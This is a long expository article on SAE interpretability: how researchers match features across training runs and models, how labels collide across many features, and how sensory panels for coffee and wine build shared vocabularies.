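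One-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, however poor the match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can be misleading. They varied the amount of training data rather than the seed, and matched SAEs for Gemma-2-2B to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. After 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. Reconstruction was close to the reference throughout. In one pair with middling similarity, the small-data SAE's latent was labelled as medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner in the reference was labelled as mathematical expressions and code.

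Published figures for consistency can differ because they measure different things. Song and colleagues report about 0.80 for SAEs with a hard limit, but this is the average cosine of matched pairs, while the 42% figure is the share of latents that passed a strict test. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and picked the settings that gave the highest consistency. They found SAEs with a hard limit more consistent than those with a penalty on total strength, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, and this disagreement remains.

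Another test measures whether two latents fire together, regardless of their directions. Researchers run the same text through both SAEs and correlate the two latents' activation strengths token by token. The median correlation was 0.90 for Lim and colleagues' matched pairs and at most 0.03 for each latent's second-best match, so the matches were not arbitrary picks from a group of similar latents. But latents that fire on the same tokens can still affect the model differently.

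The most demanding test compares effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent's contribution, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the two changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change. Since running the rest of the model for every pair is slow, Li also computed a cheaper version at the layer where the latents sit:

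$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two lists of strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the match's strengths relative to the original's. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. A match that contributed nothing would have $r = 0$ and an error of 1.

### A case where the tests disagree

In this example, latent A from Tokyo fires on "coffee" and "espresso", and latents B and C from Paris are the two candidates for a match. The numbers are invented. The first four columns show how strongly each latent fires on a word, and the rest compare that latent with A.

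| Latent | coffee | espresso | coffin | table | Cosine | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.05 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |

B is an excellent match by direction but no better than chance by correlation. C fails by direction, although its correlation is perfect. Neither counts as a match by effect. For B, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so the error is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 = 1.05$. For C, $\rho = 1$ and the error is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. If Paris matched by direction alone, it would give the name "coffee" to a latent that fires on "coffin". If it matched by correlation alone, the name would fit the texts the latent fires on but not what the latent adds to the model's activations.

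Li found such disagreements in real models, though these were image models rather than language models. Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. The share that passed on effect was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. Matches to SAEs with random decoder directions never passed, and neither did randomly shuffled matches. In the middle layer, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder still failed.

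The version that takes less compute gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting, so it is a good screen, but it can miss a difference that grows in later layers. On images that Li had not used before, one pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output.

Li also wanted to know whether latents that pass keep their names, the most important question here, but couldn't find out because more than nine in ten latents had no name. The names came from the object categories in a standard image collection, and those latents didn't match any category well enough.

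### Recurrence across models

A name would be more useful if it carried over from one model to another. Comparing directions between models is harder because two models can lay out their activations differently even when they compute the same thing. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post, describes models that differ only in their seed but have activation spaces rotated relative to each other. The usual comparison still gave average cosines of around 0.9, but one model's SAE failed on the other model's activations.

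Researchers have therefore relied more on correlating activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Matching separately trained SAEs pairs only a minority of their latents, so more recent studies train one dictionary for several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the reconstruction quality of separate SAEs. Its latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs matched after training, and descriptions of its latents carried over from model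 to model.

Training rewarded this agreement, so it doesn't show that the models would have learned the same latents separately. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) offers a partial check. It translates each model's activations into a common format and trains one SAE on four models. For any two of them, the sets of 32 latents active on the same input overlapped by about 0.6, or roughly 24 shared latents out of 32. The overlap was just as high with OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. One shared latent responds to cardinal numbers and another to words for nationalities. Both are familiar concepts, for which recurrence across models is probably easiest to establish.

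### Are unstable latents worth naming?

One objection is that researchers should name only the latents that recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared across runs. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Because unstable latents fired less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one, but this still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents' labels were also more often about spelling, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them, against 11% for stable latents.

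Recurrence also helps with latents from an untrained network, where label scores fail. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable.

But the unstable latents from different runs lay mostly within the same part of the activation space, so they were not just noise. For example, suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No cosine between the runs exceeds 0.67, so all six latents fail the test. Yet the two sets are just different axes for the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data, where features that shared a plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while independent features reappeared in nearly all of them. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent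 in a real model.

Rarity is another problem for the objection. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. They warn that a preference for consistent features could lead researchers to overlook infrequent behaviors, minority groups and languages with little training text. Average damage to predictions is a poor guide to such features, because a feature that matters in one text in a million barely changes the average.

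The objection holds for individual latents. A latent that appears in only one of 96 runs is a poor candidate for a shared name, since nobody without that SAE could find it. But it may still be evidence of something real, and researchers who suspect so could train more SAEs on text where it fires often, or look for a group of latents that recurs together.

### What a name could attach to

The easiest option is to have the name refer to a single latent in a published SAE. Anyone with the file can find that latent, so the reference is clear. But the name applies only to that file. If the developers retrain the SAE or enlarge its dictionary, the latent may split, acquire exceptions or disappear.

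A subspace can reappear after retraining even when its individual latents don't, and it may also suit some concepts better. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts lie along curved surfaces, which an SAE may cover with many latents that each respond to one region. If a model represented temperature this way, one latent might fire only on mild weather, and the name "temperature" would apply to the whole group. A subspace is less precise, though, because it has no single strength that people could learn to judge as high or low, and its boundary can be hard to set. The space that Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, which is far too large for one name, so researchers would have to find smaller recurring pieces first.

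The remaining option is to name whatever a cluster of matched latents from several runs has in common. Researchers with a new SAE can then test whether one of its latents belongs to the cluster. This requires several training runs, although Lim and colleagues found a way to reduce the number. Using six statistics from a single run, they ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors, with latents in crowded regions more likely to recur.

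A cluster also needs a rule for membership, because two latents can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. If the directions of A and B are 45 degrees apart, and so are those of B and C, then A and C can be perpendicular. It is safer to require that every member match every other in direction, activation and effect. This will leave some latents without a name, but a looser rule would let a single name cover several features.

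The cluster is the best default unit to name in a shared vocabulary. Researchers can give a latent a provisional number until other runs reproduce it. A subspace is worth naming when a small group of directions recurs but its individual latents don't.

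## Names, descriptions and labels shared by many features

Suppose the Tokyo and Paris groups have matched their latents and agree that they are studying the same feature. They still need a name for it. The name should let other researchers find the feature and should ideally describe what the feature responds to, but a label can do one without the other.

### Pointing to a feature before anyone understands it

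Pierucci and colleagues separate designation from interpretation. Designation specifies which internal structure is under study, for example by an index number in a published SAE, a set of coordinates, or a repeatable procedure for finding it. Interpretation describes, in human concepts, the distinction that the structure encodes.

The mislabeled "coffee" latent that also fires on "coffin" shows why the difference matters. Ronge and colleagues could correct its label because its layer and index number identified it, whatever anyone believed about it. If they had only had the label to find it by, they might have found the latent in layer 18 that does respond to coffee, and concluded that nothing was wrong.

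In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how a name can keep its reference even when people's beliefs about the thing are false. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out Kripke's account. Somebody first attaches the name to a thing, either in a baptism or with a description that picks the thing out. Other people learn the name from the first users and pass it on, and each new user must intend to refer to the same thing as the person they learned it from. The descriptions people associate with the name can be wrong without breaking this chain. Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of stuff. According to *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2025), he held that pointing at the stuff itself is an essential part of fixing what "water" refers to. People who thought water was an element were therefore still talking about water.

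Zoology's naming rules tie a species name to a preserved specimen, so zoologists can revise the description without changing the name. In the 1830s, a naturalist mistook a whale's bones for a reptile's and named the animal *Basilosaurus* ("king lizard"), which is still its name.

A published SAE can serve as the specimen for a feature, but chemists can test whether a new sample is water, whereas the tests for whether two latents are the same feature sometimes disagree. Kripke's chain also depends on people deferring to whoever they learned the name from. A researcher who reads the label "coffee" already knows what coffee is, so they have little reason to look up where the label came from and may apply it to any latent that seems to fit. Finally, people can use a name to refer to a concept without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge about their own proposal.

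### Five labels for one feature

The hypothetical revised-expectation feature described earlier fires on a deceptive promise, but also on a musical cadence and an exception to a legal rule. Researchers could label it in at least five ways. The index number and the coined word below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of label | Example | What it tells a reader | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
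| Index number | latent 4,071 | Exactly which latent, in one SAE | The same number picks out something unrelated in another SAE |
| Borrowed word | deception | A familiar concept that fits some of the examples | Readers assume that the rest of the word's meaning applies too |
| Marked word | deception$_M$ | The machine's version probably differs from the human concept | Readers don't learn where it differs |
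| Descriptive phrase | "a later event overturns an earlier expectation" | When the feature fires, as far as anyone knows | The phrase may fit other features equally well |
| Coined word | velm | This is something the reader has yet to learn | The word can make a mixture look like a single thing |

The borrowed word is the most dangerous of these, because it's easy to understand and seems to need no checking. A safety team searching for "deception" would flag a piece of harmony or a tax rule. Similarly, several groups found latents that fire much more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on other text, and called them "reasoning" features. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of each latent's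 strongest tokens into text that contained no reasoning was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

Ma and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples for the remaining latents they examined. Some contained no reasoning but still activated the latent, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. Others paraphrased real reasoning and did not activate it. No latent met all of the criteria for a reasoning feature. They suggest that the SAE's pressure toward sparsity favors a simple cue that usually accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", over the many forms reasoning takes. The model may still represent reasoning across many latents at once, but a latent that activates on the word "wait" is better labeled "wait" than "reasoning".

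The marked word is safer, but a single $M$ covers every machine, and deception$_M$ in a Gemma model could differ from deception$_M$ in a Llama model. A descriptive phrase carries the most information, and researchers can correct one clause while keeping the rest. But it is awkward in a sentence, and people will probably shorten it to the borrowed word "expectation".

A coined word brings few false associations, but it conveys nothing until people learn it from examples or a model learns it as a trained neologism. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's condition that the concept should lie just beyond what learners can grasp without help.

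A record could combine an identifier for the feature, a short name for conversation and a dated description. Researchers could then revise the description as evidence came in while keeping the identifier and name, as zoologists did with *Basilosaurus*.

### One label on many features

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify a feature, because it also describes many others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision and measures it in a public set of human-written labels for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The annotators could see each feature's activations and had no time limit.

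The set has 722 features but only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone appears on 101 features. These come from both models and from 18 different sites, where a site is a particular component of a particular layer. The ten most common labels cover 38.9% of the features. (The total of 722 is a little uncertain. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma, 277 from Pythia and one duplicate, which would leave 746. The paper doesn't explain the missing 24, but they are too few to change the picture.)

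McCann's counts for the most common labels imply that a randomly chosen feature has, on average, a label that covers more than 20 features. The mean across all 235 labels is only 3.07 features per label, which can make the problem look small. More than half of the labels appear only once, but a randomly chosen feature is likely to come from one of the big groups.

McCann also measures how far a label narrows down which feature is meant, and calls the result descriptive resolution. If there are $N$ features and $n_a$ of them carry label $a$, the resolution in bits is

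$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining candidates. The term $\log_2 N$ is the number of bits needed to single out one feature among $N$. The sum is the average number of bits still needed to identify the feature after reading the label.

Suppose one label covers four of eight features, another covers two, and the last two features have labels of their own. Identifying one feature out of eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The label shared by four features leaves 2 bits unresolved, the label shared by two leaves 1 bit, and the unique labels leave none. Weighted by the share of features each label covers, the average missing information is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.25$ bits, so the resolution is $3 - 1.25 = 1.75$ bits, or 58% of the maximum.

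Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing blindly among about seven features. This number is lower than 20 because the logarithm gives less weight to the largest groups. The labels provide 61.8% of the bits needed for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia.

When a vocabulary has fewer labels than there are features, some features must share a label, because a choice among $k$ labels carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. One layer of the Qwen-Scope SAEs has 65,536 latents, so identifying one takes 16 bits. A label from a vocabulary of 1,000 carries at most 10 bits, so each label would cover about 66 latents on average.

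The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to SAE features in general. The fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural forms, the gender of nouns, or the pronouns "he" and "she", so the set is heavily weighted toward a small part of grammar. A random sample of 722 latents would cover more subjects, and fewer of them would probably share a label. On the other hand, McCann counts only labels with identical wording. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, although few readers could say how they differ.

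McCann expects features to share machine-written labels more often than these human-written ones, but hasn't measured it. Counting exact matches might well show the opposite, because the human labels average three words and language models often write a whole sentence. Two long labels can differ in wording and still fit the same features. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that machine-written explanations tend to be too broad, which makes them more likely to fit several features.

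### Shared labels as class names

A label shared by many features may still be a sound name for the class, just as "dog" is a useful word even though it doesn't identify a particular dog. "Plural nouns" may be such a label, and a model might well represent the same information in several layers as it passes from one to the next. McCann accepts that some shared labels could be harmless in this way, and that such cases would reveal something about the model rather than a fault in the labels.

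The reply works when people use the label for the whole class, as in the claim that Gemma has many features for plural nouns. But if researchers report that removing "the plural nouns feature" makes the model choose the wrong verb, they need to specify which of the 101 features they removed, because another group could remove a different one and see no effect.

The annotators' notes suggest that the features in this class differ. The annotators describe some as active in algebra or scientific contexts, one as active mainly in objects of prepositions, and others as active in several languages or as predicting forms such as "are" and "were". In the whole set, 70 features have a note, and for 39 of them the note includes a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". The annotators often knew that the label was incomplete, and anyone who copies only the label loses that information.

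A class name is therefore useful if researchers say that it names a class and add what separates the members, as in "plural nouns, in scientific text". Ten yes-or-no qualifiers would in principle be enough to distinguish all 722 features, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, but only if the qualifiers were independent. Sensory panels have a related rule that the terms in a lexicon must not overlap. "Plural nouns" and "plural animate nouns", the two most common labels in McCann's set, would break this rule.

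### Scoring a label against its neighbors

Detection scoring, in which a judge uses a label to predict which excerpts activate a latent, can't reveal collision because it doesn't test whether the label fits another latent just as well. The score depends only on the label and on where the latent fires, so two latents that have the same label and fire on the same test excerpts must get the same score, which could be excellent.

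McCann considers a simple correction: dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. But renaming the features "plural nouns 1", "plural nouns 2" and so on would restore the score. Descriptive resolution has the same weakness, since index numbers reach the full 9.50 bits without describing the features.

McCann's main proposal, discrimination scoring, avoids this because the judge has to use the meaning of the words. Suppose latent A fires on plural nouns in scientific text and latent B fires on plural nouns in recipes. To score A's label, researchers would take these steps:

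1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each latent.
2. Find the latents most similar to A. The measure is the number of texts that activate both latents, divided by the number that activate at least one. If A fires on 60 texts, B on 50 and both on 30, the similarity is 30/80, or 0.375.
3. For each of these neighbors, draw pairs of texts. One text activates A but not the neighbor, such as "the enzymes bind". The other activates the neighbor but not A, such as "chop the onions".
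4. Show the judge A's label and ask how likely the latent is to fire on each text.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates A.

The label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so the judge should be right about half the time. With "plural nouns in scientific text", it should usually choose the text with the enzymes. Eight neighbors with four pairs each make 32 pairs, so 28 correct choices would give a score of 0.875. McCann's formula counts a tie as a failure, but counting it as half a success would be fairer. The method also can't compare two latents that always fire together, because no text separates them. Researchers would then have to compare the latents' effects on the model's output.

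McCann proposes the method without running it. The closest measurement is in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which used both random silent excerpts and harder silent excerpts on which a latent with a similar direction fires. For randomly chosen latents in Gemma-2-2B, the judge rated a firing excerpt above a random silent one 83% of the time, but above a harder one only 71% of the time. The figure fell in all eight models tested, from a range of 72% to 83% to a range of 64% to 71%. Guessing would give 50%. The labels help to tell a latent from its neighbors, but much less than their ordinary scores suggest. This test is slightly easier or harder than McCann's, depending on the latent, because the neighbor could be active on the firing excerpts too.

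Some labels fail even when they don't have to distinguish a feature from its neighbors. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher labeled 40 random latents of a Gemma 3 27B SAE in three ways. One method had a language model write a label from the five excerpts that activated the latent most strongly. The other two used a separate network to describe the model's activations on those excerpts in words, then had a language model summarize the descriptions. All three methods had detection scores close to chance.

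The most likely reason is that the test used the excerpts ranked sixth to fifteenth. For one latent, the top three excerpts were about selling goods on the website Redbubble, the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. Labels based on the top five could hardly have predicted those last two. The latents may also have had no single pattern, and 40 latents are too few to be sure. The labeling model in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* received weaker excerpts as well as the top ones, which may partly explain its better scores, although the models and SAEs also differed.

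A high interpretability score does not show that a feature is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. Researchers should therefore treat detection as a minimum requirement for a label and discrimination as a further one, and use other evidence to establish that the feature is real.

### Tying the dictionary to existing words

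The opposite strategy is to change the features to suit the vocabulary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, train SAEs whose directions lie close to words that the model already has. A language model stores a direction for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding, which it uses when the token enters the network. During training, their method finds the embedding closest to each SAE direction and rewards the SAE for bringing the two closer. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

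$$\text{reconstruction error} \;-\; \lambda \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $n$ is the number of latents, $s_i$ is the cosine between latent $i$'s direction and its closest embedding, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. After training, each latent takes the name of its closest token, so nobody has to read excerpts or write a label.

In GPT-2 small, 89% to 94% of the new SAEs' latents in every layer but the last had a cosine of at least 0.8 with their token's embedding. Latents in an ordinary SAE mostly had cosines of 0.1 to 0.2, and none reached 0.8. The new SAEs reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary ones did. Forcing every direction to equal an embedding exactly made reconstructions worse on average than predicting the mean activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% of latents reached 0.8 in the first layer, but alignment was weaker in the middle layer tested and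 poor in the last.

These rates call for some caution because they count every latent in the dictionary, however rarely it fires. Training could move a latent that never fires all the way to a token without making reconstruction worse. The rate among latents that fire regularly would be more informative.

Token names could help with designation. A given model's embeddings are fixed, so researchers in Tokyo and Paris would at least choose names from the same list by the same rule, though nobody has shown that their latents would then match. Different latents can also get the same name. In the first layer of Llama, 119,016 aligned latents share 77,371 names, or about 1.5 latents per name.

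A token name is only a starting point for interpreting a feature. When GPT-2 processed a sentence about a cafe on Baker Street, the most distinctive latents had sensible-looking names such as "located", "Street" and "corner". Zhang, Yu and colleagues warn that such a name "is not a feature explanation", and that researchers still need to study when the latent fires and what it changes. Every direction also has a closest token, however far away it is. The revised-expectation feature might be named "but" or "however", and the training would have pulled its direction toward that word. A low cosine with the closest token could in principle flag a feature that no token fits, but it can't by itself show that a feature is unfamiliar, because low cosines were common in the last layer of Llama.

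## How sensory panels agree on a list of terms

People can start using a label for a model feature before anyone has checked that a second person would understand it the same way. Sensory panels guard against this by agreeing on their terms before they rate any products. Miller, Hamilton and Lahne explain in *Sensory Descriptor Analysis of Whisky Lexicons through the Use of Deep Learning* (2021) that chemistry alone can't yet predict how a food will taste, partly because people have about 350 kinds of smell receptor. So researchers have to rely on tasters' words.

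These panels use a group of methods called descriptive analysis. Panelists often take weeks or months to agree on a list of terms, which is called a lexicon.

### Who proposes terms and how panels settle disputes

The three best-known forms of descriptive analysis differ in where the terms come from. In the Flavor Profile, which dates from the late 1940s, a few trained tasters propose terms together, and the panel leader joins in the tasting and debate. In Quantitative Descriptive Analysis (QDA), from the 1970s, panelists propose terms in their own everyday words, and the leader only runs the discussion. The Spectrum method gives the panel existing lists of terms and reference samples to adapt. According to *Spectrum™ Descriptive Analysis Method*, Gail Civille created it in the 1970s after working with the Flavor Profile at General Foods, adding statistics and a finer scale of more than 150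 points.

The methods also handle disagreement differently. Three panelists might score the bitterness of a coffee at 5, 6 and 10 on a 15-point scale. A Flavor Profile panel would taste it again and talk until they agreed on one number, perhaps 6. Compusense's *Discrimination Testing*, a web guide from a maker of sensory-testing software, describes a closely related method called consensus profiling, in which guided discussion produces a single profile for each product. A QDA panel would keep all three scores and average them to 7, and repeated tastings would show whether the third panelist always scores bitterness high. A Spectrum panel would compare the coffee with a reference. If the coffee tastes less bitter than a caffeine solution with a fixed score of 6.5, then 10 is too high.

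When people disagree about how to describe a model feature, the disagreement is worth keeping, at least at first. A group can settle on a description because one person is more confident or more senior, and the description won't reveal that. This is another reason for people to describe a feature independently, before they see the machine-written label or one another's descriptions, and to discuss it afterwards.

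### The brewed-coffee lexicon

Chambers, Sanchez and colleagues (2016) drew on more than one of these traditions in *Development of a “living” lexicon for descriptive sensory analysis of brewed coffee*. Their panel chose its terms by consensus, but Civille was a co-author, and a trainer from Civille's company introduced the panel to the company's commercial list of coffee terms.

The choice of coffees mattered because panelists can only name differences they have met. The researchers gathered 105 samples from 14 countries and divided them into four sets:

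- 13 arabicas from the Pitalito region of Colombia, a narrow range to start with
- 45 commercial coffees, including blends and robustas
- 27 specialty coffees that buyers thought might have unusual notes
- 20 arabicas from San Adolfo, also in Colombia, for testing whether the terms could pick up small differences

This is about as large as descriptive analysis gets, since Miller and colleagues put the usual limit at around 100 products. Many lexicons use far fewer. Suwonsichon (2019), in *The Importance of Sensory Lexicons for Research and Development of Food Products*, reviews a dozen that each cover a whole product category with only 5 to 14 samples, and suggests treating these as "initial" lexicons. For a feature, the equivalent of a broad set of coffees is a set of contexts from its whole activation range, along with texts that don't activate it. By Suwonsichon's standard, a label based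 on five top-activating excerpts would count as initial.

The coffee panel had five highly trained members, who met daily for 90 minutes over a month. For each coffee, they lifted a glass lid, took three or four short sniffs, tasted, spat, and waited 15 seconds before judging the aftertaste. Without this fixed routine, two panelists could disagree just because one had smelled the cup and the other had drunk from it. People judging a feature likewise need to see the same amount of text around each token that activates it.

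The researchers took the first terms from earlier coffee studies, and the panelists added their own. They left out many terms from a Japanese coffee lexicon because these were vague, overlapped with others or implied that a coffee was pleasant. The first set of coffees produced 74 terms, including "malt", "smoky" and "rubber-like". Seven more, such as "papery" and "skunky", came from the second set and the commercial list.

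For the third set, the researchers told the panelists to ignore the existing list, taste the coffee and write down anything new. This was sensible, because a taster who already has about 80 terms will usually find one that seems close enough. This step added "jasmine", "coconut" and "black tea", among others, and the final lexicon had 110 terms. A panel naming features could likewise describe some of the contexts from scratch after it has a draft label.

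The panelists adjusted each term's references until they all agreed. In the process they found that "roasted" covered two things. They had first scored it from light to dark, as if it were a color, but a dark roast has caramelized and burnt notes that a light roast lacks. They redefined "roasted" as the strength of the roasted character without burnt notes, and the final lexicon lists "dark roast" separately. A panel naming model features could make the same mistake with a feature that fires weakly on doubts and strongly on flat denials. Before giving both one name, the panel should ask whether the denials are stronger doubts or something different.

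The finished lexicon has up to three levels. For example, "fruity" contains "citrus fruit", which contains "lemon". The levels show how these terms overlap, so nobody should mistake "fruity" and "lemon" for rival descriptions. The overlapping feature labels "plural nouns" and "plural animate nouns" could sit on two levels of a similar tree.

Six panelists from the same research center tested the lexicon by scoring the 20 San Adolfo coffees in three rounds of measurements. Because scoring 110 terms every time would have been impractical, they scored 35 common terms for every coffee and checked off any others that applied, which brought the number in use to 50. The terms separated the coffees even though all 20 came from one small area. Three stood out for sweetness and dried fruit, and two for burnt, smoky and bitter notes.

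This shows that trained people can use the terms to tell similar coffees apart, but the testers came from the center that had built the lexicon, so a different laboratory might not use "woody" in the same way. Chambers and colleagues call for tests with other panels. Suwonsichon reviews a soy-sauce lexicon that comes closer to such a test, since panels in the United States and Thailand agreed on its 58 terms in both languages. A vocabulary for model features would need to be tested on new texts and, above all, by readers who had no part in writing the terms.

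Chambers and colleagues call their lexicon "living" because they expect others to extend it. Their samples were mostly arabicas in good condition, so the list probably lacks terms for some ways coffee can spoil. Researchers naming model features could also keep a dated list of terms and revise it whenever a feature activates unexpectedly on a new language or kind of text.

### Words that winemakers share and words they don't

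Members of a profession can use a vocabulary for a long time without agreeing on it. Winemakers have many words for tannins, the compounds that make red wine feel dry or rough in the mouth. *Understanding the meaning and structure of tannin descriptors employed by wine experts* (2026) examined how widely winemakers share these words. Fourteen winemakers from Rioja tasted nine contrasting red wines and described the tannins in their own words, using 64 distinct terms. In online interviews, 29 Spanish winemakers then went through the list, defined the terms they used and pointed out synonyms. Nobody in this second group used nine of the terms, and only six of the other 55 were used by more than 80% of the group: "aggressive", "astringent", "drying", "green", "hard" and "ripe".

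Some definitions were about texture or strength, while others were about the ripeness of the grapes, the oak barrel or how much the taster liked the wine. A few terms don't describe a sensation. "Reactive" tannins, for example, are young ones that bind strongly to proteins and may still develop, which a winemaker would have to infer from experience.

Even the six popular terms may not have a shared meaning. The interviewees weren't tasting wine, so the study couldn't test whether two people who say "green" would say it about the same wine. The researchers combined the interviewees' answers into one definition per term, but didn't test whether those definitions would help winemakers apply the terms more consistently. All the interviewees worked in Spain, and winemakers elsewhere may differ more. Similarly, many researchers may use "reasoning feature" without meaning the same thing.

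Training seems to help panelists agree on terms. Chambers and colleagues cite a comparison in which trained panelists appeared to use specific terms more consistently than cuppers, who grade coffee professionally.

### What makes a good term

According to Suwonsichon, the terms in a lexicon should be complete, singular and non-redundant. They should not express liking, and they should capture all the differences among the products. The table gives an example of a failure to meet each requirement. "Liquid" and the feature labels are illustrations, except for the two labels about plural verbs, which come from McCann's collection.

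| Requirement | Failure in a sensory lexicon | Failure in feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | A black-walnut lexicon had no "banana-like" until a later study added three cultivars | Labels based on strong activations leave out what the weak ones have in common |
| Terms don't express liking | "Elegant" tannins | "Worrying answers" |
| Each term covers one quality | "Green" tannins, which may be bitter, vegetal or harsh | "Anger or formal tone" |
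| No two terms mean the same | "Rough" and "scratchy" tannins | "Promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" |
| Terms separate the samples | "Liquid", for brewed coffee | "English text", when every text is in English |

A term can be descriptive even if people like or dislike what it describes. The researchers counted a term as positive or negative if at least 60% of the winemakers who rated it called it good or bad for a wine, and 43 of the 55 terms qualified. But "drying" is still a proper descriptive term because it describes a sensation, even though winemakers dislike it, whereas "elegant" mostly praises the wine. Labels in safety research can also mix description and judgment. For example, "strategic manipulation", a label from Anthropic's audit, combines a description with an accusation, and a reader can't tell how much of the accusation the evidence supports. A panel should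 first describe when the feature fires and leave the judgment for later.

Singularity is harder to achieve, and even in the coffee lexicon, not every term has it. The lexicon defines "nutty" as a combination of slightly sweet, brown, woody, oily, musty, astringent and bitter notes. The term is still useful if those notes usually occur together and people recognize the combination. If the woody note often varied while the others stayed the same, the panel would do better to split the term. Researchers can test a feature the same way, by changing one element of a text at a time and checking whether the activation changes.

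A term can also distinguish products that all have the quality it describes, if they have it to different degrees. Suwonsichon describes a soy-sauce lexicon with 88 terms, 19 of which applied to every sample. Ratings on those 19 were enough to distinguish naturally brewed sauces from chemically produced ones. Likewise, a feature active in nearly every text could need a name if its strength varies in a regular way.

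### Do panels name sensations that have no word?

Most terms in these lexicons borrow the name of a familiar source, as in "hazelnut", "cardboard" and "pipe tobacco", or adapt it slightly, as in "nutty" and "banana-like". Where one source isn't enough, the panel combines several. The coffee lexicon, for example, describes "phenolic" as damp, musty, like animal hide, and reminiscent of a room where riders keep their saddles. Because panels mostly give old words a narrower, agreed use, their success is only weak evidence that they could agree on how to use a newly coined word.

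Borrowing a name may be enough for many features too. A panel could name a feature after its clearest example, so the hypothetical revised-expectation feature might be called "deceptive-cadence-like". Readers could at least tell from the ending "-like" that most of the feature's texts have nothing to do with music.

Tasters have an advantage over people who study features because they can notice a flavor before they have a word for it. Someone reading the texts that activate a feature sees only the texts, and may not notice anything they have in common.

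Umami shows how a sensation without an accepted name can get one. In the early 1900s, the Japanese chemist Kikunae Ikeda noticed that broth made from konbu, a kind of kelp, had a taste he had also found in German food. Ninomiya (2015) recounts how Ikeda isolated glutamic acid from the kelp, tasted several of its salts and named their taste umami. A German chemist had already isolated the acid from wheat protein in 1866, but Ikeda was the first to connect it to a taste.

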